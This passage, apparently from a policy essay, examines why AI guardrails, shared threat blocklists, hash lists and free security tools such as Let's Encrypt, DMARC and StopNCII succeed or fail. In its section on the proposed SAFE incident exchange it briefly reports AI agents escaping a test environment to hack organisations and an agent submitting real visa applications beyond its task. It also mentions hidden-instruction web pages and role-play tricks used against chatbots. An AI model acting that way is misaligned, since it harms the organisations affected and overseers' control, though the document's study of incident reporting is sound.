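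Current AI certification schemes deal with parts of this problem. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, certifies that an organisation has procedures for managing AI. It does not certify a product's accuracy, so a company could hold the certificate and sell a guardrail that misses half of all harmful messages. AIUC-1, a standard from the AI insurer AIUC, also requires repeated technical testing. A lax certificate could lead to claims on AIUC's own policies, so AIUC has a reason to be strict that TRUSTe lacked.

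Governments can also choose who evaluates a tool, rather than leaving that choice to the vendor. The British government funded five child-protection prototypes and asked REPHRAIN, a university research centre, to evaluate them. REPHRAIN's *Evaluation Report* describes this as the first independent, public evaluation of such tools, as far as the centre knew. The centre judged privacy, security and fairness as well as performance, and committed to publishing all its results. This avoids the problem of a label that only successful applicants display, but the evaluation covered only a small part of the market.

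The best test of any AI label would be to repeat Edelman's comparison and check whether certified products cause fewer incidents than uncertified ones. That requires incident data, which insurers also lack.

### What free and open tools change

In Akerlof's market, good products disappear because the price doesn't cover their cost. The supplier of a free tool doesn't rely on the price to cover its costs, so it can keep offering a good tool, but buyers still can't tell that it's good. OpenAI's moderation endpoint, for example, is free and closed. *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (OpenAI, 2026) gives accuracy figures for it from September 2024. For instructions on self-harm, a category that includes eating disorders, the score is 0.673 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The homework company can't tell from this how many dangerous answers would get through today.

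Open tools give buyers more to inspect. Ponak's *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community* describes a growing collection of open safety models that users can audit. For a review console such as Coop, an engineer can read the code and check what happens to a flagged message. Reading is much less useful for a guardrail, because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can interpret by reading, so someone has to test it.

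Openness helps mainly by letting outsiders run those tests without the vendor's permission. Young left out commercial guardrails because their terms of service restrict adversarial testing. Only a few skilled people need to test an open guardrail if they publish what they find. But attackers can study it too, and its score may fall as they learn to evade it.

The lemons problem can also arise with free tools, because they still take staff time to install and run. Suppose the two guardrails from the earlier example are free, but either one would cost the homework company $7,000 a year in staff time. If the company can't tell them apart, it expects a benefit of $6,000 from either and turns both down, although the good one would leave it $3,000 better off. A funder could fix this by paying for a trustworthy comparison instead of a third guardrail.

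## What have shared blocklists and hash lists achieved?

A shared list is easier to use than a guardrail because someone else has already judged each item. If the homework company checks web addresses against a blocklist before its chatbot opens them, its staff don't have to decide which pages are dangerous. But the company then relies on other people to find the bad pages, report them quickly and keep harmless pages off the list.

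### From report to block

Phishing is fraud that uses a fake message or website, usually imitating a bank. *An Empirical Analysis of Phishing Attack and Defense* (Moore, 2008) describes two responses to a report of a fake site. The site's address goes onto a blacklist, and an add-on in the user's browser checks pages against that list. Meanwhile, the bank asks whoever hosts the page to remove it. If the criminals registered a domain name for the fraud, the bank also asks the company that manages the registration to suspend it. Removing the page protects everyone, including people whose software doesn't use the blacklist.

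Somebody has to check each report before it goes on the list. PhishTank, a free public list, leaves this to volunteers, who vote on whether each reported site is a fraud. Voting is slow, according to the discussion under Moore's post *How can we co-operate to tackle phishing?* on Light Blue Touchpaper, a security research blog. One former contributor also complained there that some voters approved a fraudulent email if it contained a single genuine link.

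Spam lists mostly contain the numerical internet addresses of machines that send junk mail. A mail server looks up the sender's address and can refuse the message if it finds a match. Entries go out of date when an owner cleans up an infected machine or the address passes to another customer. *Reading the Tea Leaves*, by Li, Dunn and colleagues, found one address list that kept entries for 90 days and another that kept them for 30. Keeping entries longer delays attackers' return but blocks more innocent people.

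### Fingerprints of known images

Fingerprints of files do not go out of date in this way, because a file with different contents is a different file. The simplest method, exact matching, uses software to turn each file into a short string of characters, which is always the same for identical files. Sexton (2026), in *Separating fact from fiction*, writes that computers have long used such fingerprints to check files and detect viruses. Sexton is the chief technology officer of the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child abuse images and gets them removed. Exact matching misses an image if even one pixel has been changed, because the new string is completely different.

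Near matching, or perceptual hashing, gives similar fingerprints to images that look alike. Microsoft's PhotoDNA works this way, so it can recognise a known image after someone has cropped or resized it. Suppose a fingerprint consists of 256 zeros and ones, and the software accepts up to 31 differences as a match. A resized copy might differ in only 12 places and so would match. Two unrelated images would differ in about 128 places if their fingerprints were random. Allowing more differences would catch more heavily altered copies but also produce more false matches.

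Even near matching finds only altered copies of listed pictures, so it can't recognise new images, whether photographed or generated by AI. StopNCII, a service for adults who fear that someone will share their intimate images, partly solves this problem by letting them add to the list themselves. It computes each image's fingerprint on the user's own device and sends only the fingerprint to participating platforms, which can then block the image the first time someone tries to post it.

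Lists also miss known material when companies use different kinds of fingerprint. The *Annual transparency report 2025* from the Tech Coalition, an industry group for child safety, describes this problem for video. Of the 57 members that answered the coalition's survey, 37 use PhotoDNA to fingerprint images. For video, members use several systems, and fingerprints made for one cannot be converted to another. The coalition has therefore worked with the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, Meta, Google and the nonprofit Thorn to fingerprint the center's known abuse videos again in more formats. They processed 435,000 videos in 2025, bringing the total to more than 784,000.

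Those numbers measure how much material companies can now recognise, but not how much less of it circulates. Sexton writes that people still upload some images after decades, and that the amount organisations detect differs from the amount that exists. A rise in matches could mean better detection or more abuse.

### What secrecy cost the banks

Researchers have more directly measured the harm from not sharing data on phishing sites. Banks often hire specialist takedown companies to get fake sites removed. These companies said they did it within a few hours, but Moore and Richard Clayton, a computer scientist at Cambridge, repeatedly found that sites stayed up for several days on average. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing*, written by Clayton, explains the difference. One company often knew about a site imitating another company's client but didn't share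 the address, so the company hired to remove the site didn't know it existed.

Moore and Clayton could see this because they received lists from both companies, from PhishTank, from another volunteer group and from a firm whose brand criminals were imitating. *Co-operating to tackle “phishing”?* (Clayton, 2008) gives figures for 395 fake sites on free web hosts and 193 on hacked computers.

| Where the fake site was | Did the brand's owner know about it? | Mean lifetime | Median lifetime |
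|---|---|---|---|
| Free web host | Yes | 4.3 hours | 0 hours |
| Free web host | No | 114.7 hours | 29 hours |
| Hacked computer | Yes | 3.5 hours | 0 hours |
| Hacked computer | No | 103.8 hours | 10 hours |

Sites in the study lasted about five days longer on average when the responsible takedown company never learned of them, and about two days longer when it learned late. The medians are much lower than the means, so a minority of very long-lived sites account for most of the extra time, and some of those may have had few visitors by the end. The study was also observational, and sites that escape one company's notice may be harder to remove for other reasons. Still, a company can't request the removal of a site it doesn't know about. According to Harvard Magazine's *Tyler Moore explains how the bad guys take over personal computers*, more than a third of the pages imitating the two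 companies' client banks were unknown to the company with the contract.

Moore and Clayton also estimated the money at risk, using what Clayton called a "rough and ready model" of how many visitors a site attracts and what they lose. Over six months, sites imitating the first company's client banks put $276 million at risk, and sharing would have reduced this to $113 million. For the second company's banks, sharing would have reduced the amount only from $32 million to $28.5 million. The researchers estimated the total cost of not sharing at $326 million a year for these two companies alone.

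Sharing would therefore have cut the risk by 59% for one company's clients and 11% for the other's. The second company had little to gain and would have been helping a competitor. Its better coverage may have come from having smaller clients rather than from greater effort, since Clayton found that companies missed a larger share of the sites imitating big banks. He thought the banks should force the companies to share, because the banks were paying them and stood to gain the most.

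### How complete and accurate are threat feeds?

A threat feed is a regularly updated list of addresses, files or other signs of an attack. Li and colleagues compared 47 feeds of internet addresses, most of them over nearly eight months from December 2017. In the feeds that list machines scanning the internet for weaknesses, 73% of the addresses appeared on only one feed. The share was 88% for machines trying to guess passwords and above 97% for the other four categories. When a large feed and a small one listed the same addresses, the large feed did not always list them first.

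These results support treating a shared list as a case of total effort, in which every contributor adds something. Even some of the small feeds consisted mostly of addresses that no other feed had. If one organisation could see nearly everything, its feed would contain most of the addresses on the others, and a funder could pay for that feed alone.

Paying more does not solve the problem. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) studied two leading threat intelligence vendors in a market segment where subscriptions cost roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. Because the licences forbid customers to show the data to outsiders, one of the researchers took an internship at a firm that subscribed to both. Both vendors tracked 22 of the same attacker groups, but only 2.5% to 4.0% of the addresses, domain names and files linked to those groups appeared in both feeds. When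 an item did appear in both, the second vendor listed it a month later on average.

Some arithmetic shows how little each vendor may have seen. Suppose the two vendors were equally good and each found a random share, c, of everything the attackers used. Both would find c² of it, and at least one would find 2c − c². The part found by both, as a share of everything found, would be

c² / (2c − c²) = c / (2 − c)

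If this share is 4%, c is about 7.7%, so each vendor would have missed more than 90% of items. The true value of c could be higher, because the vendors probably did not search at random. For example, if one sees mostly attacks on European banks and the other mostly attacks on American banks, they would overlap very little even if each covered its own area well.

Bouwman and colleagues also interviewed 14 security professionals who used paid feeds. Poor coverage worried them less than the researchers had expected. They wanted short, well-chosen lists that would not waste analysts' time, and they judged feeds mostly by informal rules of thumb. A vendor with such customers gains little by finding the attacks it misses. Akerlof's argument predicts the same weakness for guardrails.

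Mistakes are harder to count, since nobody has a complete list of which addresses are really malicious. Li and colleagues looked for entries that were almost certainly wrong or would cause serious disruption if blocked. Of the 47 feeds, 33 contained at least one address that no machine on the public internet could have been using at the time. In 13 feeds, such addresses made up more than 1% of the entries, although some spam lists include them on purpose. Another 3,489 entries on one commercial list of malware addresses belonged to companies that deliver web pages for hundreds of thousands of sites. A firm that automatically blocked those addresses could cut off many harmless sites along with the malicious one. These checks detect only the most obvious mistakes, so they give a minimum error rate.

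A free community list from the coronavirus pandemic was most useful against the new kind of fraud it was created for. *Helping hands* (2022) found that existing abuse detection systems had already flagged 58.4% of all the domain names on the list when the community added them, but only 25.1% of those related to COVID-19. However, only 1.4% to 3.6% of the list concerned COVID-19, because it had drifted towards ordinary phishing, which other lists already covered. A free list for AI abuse could easily drift in the same way, since familiar threats are easier to collect and confirm.

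### Why members hold back

The list was part of what takedown companies sold. Eric Olson, a vice president at the takedown company Cyveillance, replied to Moore and Clayton that finding sites quickly requires heavy investment. He argued that if the strongest companies had to give their data to weaker competitors, they would leave the business and the banks would have only the worst suppliers. Moore accepted that free-riding was a concern but doubted that it would drive out all the best companies. He also pointed out that antivirus firms had shared samples of suspect software since the early 1990s without destroying their industry.

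A company that wants to share its data may not be allowed to. An employee of PhishLabs, another takedown company, explained that much of the industry's data came from internet providers whose contracts prohibited passing it on, so those providers would have had to agree to sharing too.

Reports about a firm's own failures are more sensitive than reports about a criminal's website. Hoefer (2026) observes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a candid report may show what went wrong, when the company found out and which safeguards were inadequate. Other firms need this information to avoid the same failure, but a plaintiff or prosecutor would look for it too. Suppose the homework company discovers that its chatbot gave 12 pupils dangerous advice about eating. A report to a shared pool would mostly help other deployers, and a family's lawyer could use it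 against the company.

A mistaken report creates a different legal risk. If a list wrongly includes an honest business, customers may be unable to reach it, and the business may sue the contributor that reported it or the list's operator. Contributors gain so little from each report that even a small chance of a lawsuit can deter them from reporting.

### Rules that make sharing worthwhile

Moore proposed a members-only club in answer to Olson. Each takedown company would send everything it found to a trusted third party, which would combine the lists and pass them to all members at once. Each member would then pick out the sites imitating its own clients, check them and get them removed. An auditor would periodically work out who had helped whom.

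In Moore's example, 500 sites imitate a bank that has hired company A. Company A finds 400 and company B finds the other 100. Another 500 sites imitate a bank that has hired company B. Company B finds 300 and company A finds the other 200. When they share their lists, company A gives 200 useful addresses and receives 100, so company B pays it a finder's fee for the extra 100. At $40 a site, the payment would be $4,000.

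The club deals with free-riding by excluding non-members, which makes the list a club good, and through a fee that rewards members who find more addresses than they use. The fee would also suit small firms better than a rule requiring equal contributions. A company with few clients would need few addresses from the others, so it would owe little even if it found none itself.

But the fee gives members new reasons to cheat. A company could copy an address from the shared list and claim to have found the site independently. Moore suggested planting a few false addresses that appear nowhere else, so that any company claiming to have found one would be caught. Readers of his post pointed out that a company could also create fake phishing sites and charge its rivals for finding them, or submit every address it came across in the hope that some were bad. The auditor would have to investigate suspicious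 finds and penalise members whose reports were often wrong.

One reader proposed releasing the lists free after a delay, as some financial news services do. The PhishLabs employee thought this could work, but Moore objected that speed was essential. The lifetimes in the table support him, since brand owners had the sites they knew about removed within about four hours on average. A day-old list would still have helped with the longest-lived sites. Harvard Magazine reports that Moore tried and failed to persuade takedown companies to share.

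Confidentiality can make other kinds of report easier to share. A phishing address is useful even if recipients don't know who found it or who fell for it, so the organiser can remove the contributor's name. Closed membership also makes it harder for attackers to learn that someone has spotted them. Li and colleagues describe Facebook's ThreatExchange, a closed community in which hundreds of companies exchanged data. However, outsiders can't check a closed list for mistakes.

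Members also need a way to correct those mistakes. Sexton says detection systems must have robust ways for people to challenge false positives. This is especially important for hash lists because their entries do not expire. An internet address listed by mistake may drop off a list after 30 days, but a wrong image fingerprint can keep blocking an innocent picture until someone removes it. The person affected can't inspect a list of illegal images to find the error, so somebody independent has to check it.

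### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

On 4 August 2026, the Linux Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects, published a draft for an exchange of reports about AI security failures. *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) lists contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat among the draft's writers. They belong to the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry coalition. Cybersecurity Dive reports that OpenAI's models had recently hacked Hugging Face, among other organisations, after escaping a test environment.

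The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) would mainly deal with AI agents, which can take actions on other computers. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would have to report when an AI system gets into someone else's system without permission, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a real target after its operator suspects it has no permission. They would also report certain near misses. A company could not excuse itself by saying it had believed the target was a simulation.

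Members would keep the evidence, including the agent's instructions, its record of actions and the permissions it held. The draft sets these deadlines:

| When | What the member does |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notifies affected organisations |
| Within 72 hours | Tells customers about a credible exposure of their data |
| Within 4 business days | Sends SAFE a confidential first report |
| Within 30 days | Publishes a preliminary account, where appropriate |
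| Within 90 days | Reports on its repairs |

SAFE would look for failures that recur across companies and recommend ways to prevent them. The Linux Foundation says SAFE could also publish reusable tests, detection rules, recommended settings, guidance on responding to incidents, and policies that software can apply directly. A small developer could use any of these without reading the original reports. The exchange would be relevant to the homework company if its chatbot leaked pupils' names, but the forty cruel messages would not be reportable.

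SAFE is modelled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects voluntary, confidential reports so the whole industry can learn from them. Justin Boitano, an NVIDIA executive, compared the software around an agent to a flight recorder because it can monitor everything the agent does. Axios notes that SAFE has no formal safe harbour, a rule that would protect a company from legal consequences for what it reports. Even a confidential report may harm the company that filed it if a court can demand to see it.

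Another NVIDIA executive told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. That is encouraging, but NVIDIA helped write the proposal, and agreeing with a draft is much easier than reporting your own failure. OpenAI and Anthropic do not belong to the alliance, according to Cybersecurity Dive, so the exchange could miss incidents at two of the most important developers. In September 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a request for comments, and the alliance has yet to show that members will report anything.

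Governments have begun to build similar channels. In October 2026, three US agencies published voluntary guidance on incidents in which an AI agent breaks through its operator's controls without being told to. Hoefer reports that the guidance includes ways to tell the agencies about both incidents and near misses. In one example of such behaviour, an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice visa form. When that form failed to load, the model found the real one and submitted 20 incomplete applications between May and August. Nobody processed them, but the failure could easily recur at other companies that test agents on copies of real websites.

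*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 paper from the AI governance think tank GovAI, explains why existing laws have not produced this kind of learning. California officials said the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the threshold for compulsory reporting. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU rules do not require developers to share what they learn with the rest of the industry. GovAI recommends trying out safe harbours to encourage early, honest reports, together with compulsory reporting of near misses. A safe harbour would reduce the legal risk of reporting, though a company might still keep quiet to protect its reputation.

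### Exchanges that already work

The most developed exchange involving technology companies is Lantern, which the Tech Coalition started as a pilot in 2023. It deals with child sexual exploitation, whether or not AI is involved. Offenders may approach a child on one service, share images on another and collect money through a third, so each company sees only part of the activity. Lantern lets companies share signals such as accounts and web addresses. In one case, Block, the company behind Cash App, used signals from Meta to find and close 18 connected payment accounts. Microsoft then acted against several Xbox accounts.

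In 2025, 31 companies shared nearly a million signals through Lantern. These contributed to action against 31,504 accounts, 27,646 web addresses and 17,778 pieces of content, or roughly one action for every 13 signals. A correct signal can lead to no action, because it may concern somebody who has never used the other companies' services. The figures don't show how many of the offenders the companies would have caught without Lantern. Even so, Lantern is good evidence that competitors will share sensitive information when the harm is severe and none of them gains commercially from keeping it secret.

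The coalition's members have extended some of this cooperation to AI. Representatives of leading AI companies helped design a standard form for reporting AI-generated abuse images to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. The form records the user's instructions and the model's output. Model developers created a separate form for illegal images that their own safety tests produce by accident, so that investigators don't waste time looking for a suspect.

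Reporting is less organised for other flaws in AI models. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) found that independent researchers lacked legal protection and a system for reporting flaws. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* adds that an attack on one model will often work on others. A researcher may therefore need to warn a dozen organisations, and filling in all their forms can take a day or more. A common form, such as the one the initiative built, saves that time, but each organisation still has to repair its own system.

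### Which AI threats can be listed?

A list works best when the attacker needs something to stay the same. A phishing site must keep its address for as long as criminals want people to click the link in their emails. A malicious software package, which is code that developers download and build into their products, must keep its name so that people can find it. The same is true of a malicious add-on for AI agents, such as a calendar tool that secretly copies passwords. An attacker can republish either under a new name, but then has to attract users again.

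A harmful request has no such weakness, because the person who writes it also uses it. A ten-word sentence with two possible substitutes for each word has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, versions with roughly the same meaning. The user can also switch languages or spread the request over several messages, so a blocklist of exact sentences would be nearly useless.

| Threat | What a shared list can hold | How an attacker avoids it |
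|---|---|---|
| Known abuse image | A perceptual fingerprint | Makes a new image |
| Malicious package or agent add-on | Its name, version, publisher and exact fingerprint | Publishes it again under another name |
| Web page with hidden instructions for AI agents | Its address | Moves the page |
| Abusive account | The account name, email address or payment details | Opens another account |
| Harmful request | The exact wording, which is of little use | Rewords it |

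Near matching works for altered photographs because they are still copies of the same picture, but it works less well for the last row because similar sentences can have opposite purposes. "How many of these tablets are dangerous?" might come from a pupil in distress or from one who is worried about a younger brother. A system that blocked everything close to a known harmful question would block both. Telling them apart requires a classifier that considers the context, which brings back the misses and false alarms that lists of known items largely avoid.

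Firms can still share what they learn about harmful requests, but in a form that helps with wordings nobody has seen yet. If the homework company finds that pupils can get dangerous advice by pretending to write a play, it could contribute 50 varied examples of the trick. Other deployers could test their chatbots on them, and guardrail developers could use them as training data. SAFE hopes to publish tests and detection rules of this kind. These take more work to use than a hash list, since each firm has to run the tests and fix any failures, and they become less useful once attackers switch to a different trick.

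Sharing lists of banned accounts is harder than the table suggests. A shared list could stop a bully banned by one chatbot from going straight to the next, but only if he uses the same email address or payment card. Many homework chatbots would know him only by a school login, which other companies couldn't use to identify him. And if the first company mistook a joke for bullying, the list could shut a child out of several services at once. An appeal to that company would therefore have to correct the entry everywhere.

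## Why was some free security adopted and some ignored?

A shared list protects people only on the services that check it, and plenty of cheap security goes unused. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) cites a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks of release. Most updates are free. Murphy and Stone suspect that leaders at the other firms don't expect an attack, or expect it to do little damage.

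Some free security has nevertheless spread to most of the web. Four tools that cost little or nothing show how much uptake can differ: Let's Encrypt, which issues web certificates; DNSSEC, which authenticates internet address lookups; DMARC, which helps stop forged email; and StopNCII, the hash list of intimate images.

### Let's Encrypt

When a web address begins with "https", the connection is encrypted, so nobody between the visitor and the site can read or alter what they exchange. The site needs a certificate, a file signed by an organisation that browsers trust, which confirms that an encryption key belongs to that site. According to *Let's Encrypt*, a 2019 paper by the founders of the service of the same name, getting a certificate used to require a site's operator to create a key with arcane software, prove control of the domain name by hand, and pay. Small sites found this burdensome,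 and large hosting companies found it hard to build into their systems.

Let's Encrypt removed both the price of a certificate and the manual work of getting one. Software on the site's server requests a certificate, and Let's Encrypt replies with a challenge, such as putting a particular file at a particular address on the site. The software does this, Let's Encrypt fetches the file, and the site gets its certificate. The standard certificate lasts about three months, and the software repeats the procedure before it expires.

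The Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), the nonprofit that runs Let's Encrypt, issued its first certificate in September 2015 and its millionth in March 2016, according to ISRG's *10 years* (2025). By September 2018 it was issuing a million certificates a day. In its annual report, ISRG (2025) counted 762 million websites using the service, up from 492 million a year earlier.

A better measure of security is the share of page loads that are encrypted. In Firefox, that share rose from below 30% worldwide to about 80% in roughly five years and has stayed there since. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern for Chrome, from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020, followed by a plateau. Hundreds of millions of sites have since joined Let's Encrypt without much changing the overall share. ISRG believes Let's Encrypt is now growing because the web itself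 is growing.

Price alone cannot explain the rise in website encryption. StartCom had offered free basic certificates for years before 2015, but customers had to apply for and install them by hand, and most small sites stayed unencrypted.

Automation mattered partly because it let hosting companies act for their customers. *How to bring HTTPS to the masses*, a study of Let's Encrypt's first year, attributes 68% of the growth to hosting companies. *No domain left behind* (2016) found that Shopify, OVH and Automattic (which runs WordPress.com) together hosted 47% of the domains with Let's Encrypt certificates. A florist with a site on WordPress.com, for example, got encryption without asking for it.

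Owners who had to do some of the work themselves did not always finish it. *Shedding Light on the Adoption of Let's Encrypt* (2016) found that only 54% of domains were using the certificates they had obtained, and that many servers had configuration errors. *No domain left behind* found more encouraging evidence of persistence, as 70% of domains remained active after their first certificate. But both results show that counting the certificates issued overstated the number of protected sites.

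Browsers later added pressure. In January 2017, Chrome began labelling unencrypted pages that asked for passwords or card numbers as "Not secure", and in July 2018 it extended the label to all unencrypted pages. Eavesdropping mainly harmed visitors, so a shopkeeper might not have cared about it. But the same shopkeeper might have cared about losing customers who saw the warning.

The dates only partly separate these causes. Encryption was already spreading in 2015 and 2016, so the labels can't have started the rise, although Google announced them in advance and some owners probably acted early. Let's Encrypt can't have caused all of the early rise either. *How to bring HTTPS to the masses* reports that it covered at least about 2% of domains after a year, and these were mostly small sites on cheap shared hosting. Page loads are concentrated on popular sites, whose owners could already afford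 certificates. Most likely, big sites produced much of the early rise in encrypted page loads for their own reasons, while Let's Encrypt and the hosts brought encryption to small sites that would otherwise have gone without. None of these studies compares similar sites with and without each influence, so the size of each effect is unknown.

In Chrome on Linux, 84% of page loads are encrypted, but the figure is nearly 97% if private sites, such as pages on an office network, are left out. Both kinds of site are loaded in the same browser, but getting a trusted certificate is still complicated for private ones. A certificate authority can't automatically check who owns a private address like 192.168.0.1, because many networks use the same one. Uptake is lower where automation fails, though the comparison is imperfect because private sites are also harder to attack and their owners have less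 to fear.

Some public sites remained unencrypted even though a free tool automated the switch. Thompson and colleagues contacted the companies responsible for the most unencrypted page loads and concluded that for many, the switch "simply has not received attention". Google planned to address this by strengthening Chrome's default settings from October 2026, so that the browser would ask users' permission before they first open any public site without encryption.

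### DNSSEC and the registrar discounts

Before opening a site, a browser looks up the numerical address behind the site's name. An attacker who forges the answer can send pupils who want the homework chatbot to a different machine. DNSSEC adds a digital signature to the answer. Whoever manages the site's address records has to sign them and send a fingerprint of the key to the registry, the organisation that runs an ending such as .com or .nl. The visitor's resolver, the computer that performs the look-up, then has to check the signature.

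DNSSEC, a standard for signing domain name records, is free and dates from the 1990s, but few people used it twenty years later. *A Longitudinal, End-to-End View of the DNSSEC Ecosystem* (Chung, van Rijswijk-Deij and colleagues, 2017) found that about 1% of .com, .net and .org domains had tried to deploy it, and that 31% of those domains had not published all the records needed to check their signatures. Of the resolvers studied, 82% asked for signatures but only 12% checked them.

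A site owner could reasonably decide not to sign. Suppose signing would save a site $100 a year if every resolver checked signatures. If resolvers check only 12% of look-ups, it saves $12, and a mistake in the signature makes the site unreachable for the visitors whose resolvers do check. An https certificate also gives some protection against the same attack, because an impostor's machine normally can't produce a valid one. Resolver operators also gain little from checking when almost nobody signs. This is close to the coordination problem in Kunreuther and Heal's model.

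The Dutch and Swedish registries, which run .nl and .se, gave registrars a financial reason to sign domain names by charging them less for signed ones. Registrars sell domain names to the public and often manage the address records too. By 2017, roughly half of the names in both .nl and .se were signed, compared with 1% in .com. The .com share has risen since then but is still below 10%.

A very small discount can work because a registrar collects it on every name. Suppose the discount is 30 cents per name per year. The owner of one domain wouldn't spend an afternoon setting up signing to save 30 cents. But a registrar with 500,000 names would save $150,000 a year, which could easily pay for an engineer to automate the signing. Its customers would then get DNSSEC by default, just as the florist got a certificate.

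Other differences between countries might explain part of the gap. The Swedish registry, for example, was an early supporter of DNSSEC and had promoted it for years. But a second paper by Chung and colleagues from 2017, *Understanding the Role of Registrars in DNSSEC Deployment*, gives better evidence that the discounts mattered. It describes registrars that signed their customers' names under endings with a discount but left the same customers' .com names unsigned, even though they already had the skills and software to sign them. The paper also shows that when domain owners used an outside company such as Cloudflare to manage their records, and so had to copy some information to the registrar themselves, about 40% never completed the process.

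The discounts were less successful at producing good security. Le, van Rijswijk-Deij and colleagues studied .nl and .se in *Economic Incentives on DNSSEC Deployment: Time to Move from Quantity to Quality* (2018) and found that operators often fell short of recommended practice, for example by not replacing their keys regularly. A registrar earns the discount for a signature that passes the registry's check, and earns nothing extra for managing the keys carefully. If a funder paid AI companies to install a free guardrail, the companies might likewise run it on whatever settings caused them the least trouble.

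### DMARC after Google and Yahoo's rule

The sender's name on an email is as easy to forge as a return address on an envelope. DMARC lets the owner of a domain tell other mail systems how to treat messages that carry the domain's name but fail authentication. The owner can choose "none" (deliver them as usual and send reports), "quarantine" (treat them as suspicious) or "reject".

Publishing a policy is free and takes one line in the domain's records, but making a strict policy safe costs money. The homework company might send invoices through an accounting service, newsletters through a marketing service and password resets from its own server. If it forgets to authorise the accounting service and then chooses "reject", schools stop receiving their invoices. Yet most of the benefit of a strict policy goes to the people who would otherwise have been fooled by forged mail.

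In October 2023 Google and Yahoo announced that bulk senders would have to authenticate their mail and publish a DMARC policy from February 2024. Google applied the rule to anyone sending about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. Mail from senders that did not comply could be delayed, sent to spam or refused. Microsoft introduced a similar rule for Outlook.com in 2025.

EasyDMARC, a company that sells help with the standard, surveyed 1.8 million of the most used email domains and found that about 27% had a valid DMARC record in 2023 and about 48% had one in 2025. The increase can't all be attributed to the rule, because uptake was already rising before it and the survey doesn't separate bulk senders from other domains. Still, the increase was fast for a standard that was more than ten years old.

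Google and Yahoo accepted a DMARC policy of "none", and many senders chose it. In 2025, fewer than 8% of the domains in EasyDMARC's survey told mail systems to reject forged messages. Senders mostly did only what their own deliveries required, much as Dutch and Swedish registrars did what the discount required. The rule still had an effect because it also made bulk senders authenticate their messages, which helps Gmail tell them from forgeries. Google reported a 65% drop in unauthenticated messages reaching Gmail users, or about 265 billion fewer in 2024.

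Google could do this because senders need access to Gmail's users. Google also had little to lose by carrying out the threat, since refusing suspicious mail improves Gmail. An AI provider has similar power over deployers that rent its models, but it loses a paying customer whenever it cuts one off.

### StopNCII before and after Ofcom's rule

StopNCII is free for people who want to keep their intimate images offline. Platforms pay towards the cost of taking part and have to connect the list to their own systems. The pornography and subscription site OnlyFans said the connection took about 80 hours of engineering time, plus four or five hours of upkeep a month.

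The list started in late 2021. It built on detection tools from Meta, whose Facebook and Instagram were among the first partners, according to The Star's *Google plans partnership to fight nonconsensual images* (2025). TikTok and Bumble joined a year later, and Microsoft later added the list to Bing. These are well-known companies with reputations to protect, and most others did not join. David Wright, who runs SWGfL, the British charity behind StopNCII, said in evidence for the Women and Equalities Committee's *Tackling non-consensual intimate image abuse* (2024) that 12 platforms had signed up and another 12 or 13 were joining, but that "there should be thousands".

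Adoption grew slowly over the following year. The list had 15 partner platforms in autumn 2025, and UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025) named Bluesky, F2F and SafetyKit as the latest to join that November. The number of images that people had asked it to protect had almost doubled in a year, to 2 million, so demand from victims was growing much faster than the number of platforms using the list.

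Wright attributed this to the law, which did not regulate intimate images of adults as it did other illegal material. Companies usually assign engineers to work that regulators require before voluntary projects, and he told the committee that a legal obligation would change those priorities. Some companies had other reasons. Pinterest thought its filters for explicit images were sufficient, though Wright pointed out that a picture can ruin someone's life without showing nudity. Google cited problems making the database work with its own systems. It announced in September 2025 that it would adopt the list, which it was still testing at the time.

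Other sites did not want to solve the problem. Sophie Mortimer, who manages SWGfL's helpline for victims, told the committee that the business model of some platforms depended entirely on sharing such images. Reducing the price or engineering time would not persuade such a site to install the list.

In May 2026 Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, decided to add hash matching for intimate images to its codes of practice. Ofcom's *Detecting intimate image abuse* (2026) says a service should use a database at least as good as StopNCII. The measure took effect on 30 September. It applies to services where users can share images, if the risk of intimate image abuse is high and the service is mainly for pornography, is used to store or share files, or has more than 700,000 monthly UK users. Large services are also covered at medium risk. A service may use another method but must prove that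 it is equally effective (Ofcom, 2026). Fines can reach 10% of worldwide revenue.

Compliance takes more than the 80 hours. Anyone can submit a fingerprint to StopNCII without showing anyone the image, so a match might be a mistake. Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) tell services to review the content the first time it matches an unverified fingerprint. Services should also review the system's accuracy at least every six months, record how they chose its settings, and have people check an appropriate share of all matches.

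Ofcom opened an enforcement programme on 9 September and contacted 25 services it considered high-risk. Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026) reports that by 26 October, several of them were installing StopNCII, several had blocked users in the UK, and Ofcom had opened investigations into two adult services.

The same rule could produce such different responses because a site can adopt the list, ignore the rule, or leave the UK, and a profit-seeking owner picks whichever costs least. Suppose engineers cost $100 an hour. Then 80 hours of installation and 54 hours of upkeep cost $13,400 in the first year, excluding fees and review. If a site that ignores the rule has a one-in-five chance of a $200,000 fine, the expected cost of ignoring it is $40,000.

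| Site | Cost of adopting | Cost of ignoring the rule | Cost of blocking UK users | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earns $60,000 a year from UK users | $13,400 | $40,000 | $60,000 | Adopt |
| Earns $5,000 a year from UK users | $13,400 | $40,000 | $5,000 | Block |
| Earns $60,000 from UK users, and would lose $70,000 in sales without abusive images | $83,400 | $40,000 | $60,000 | Ignore |

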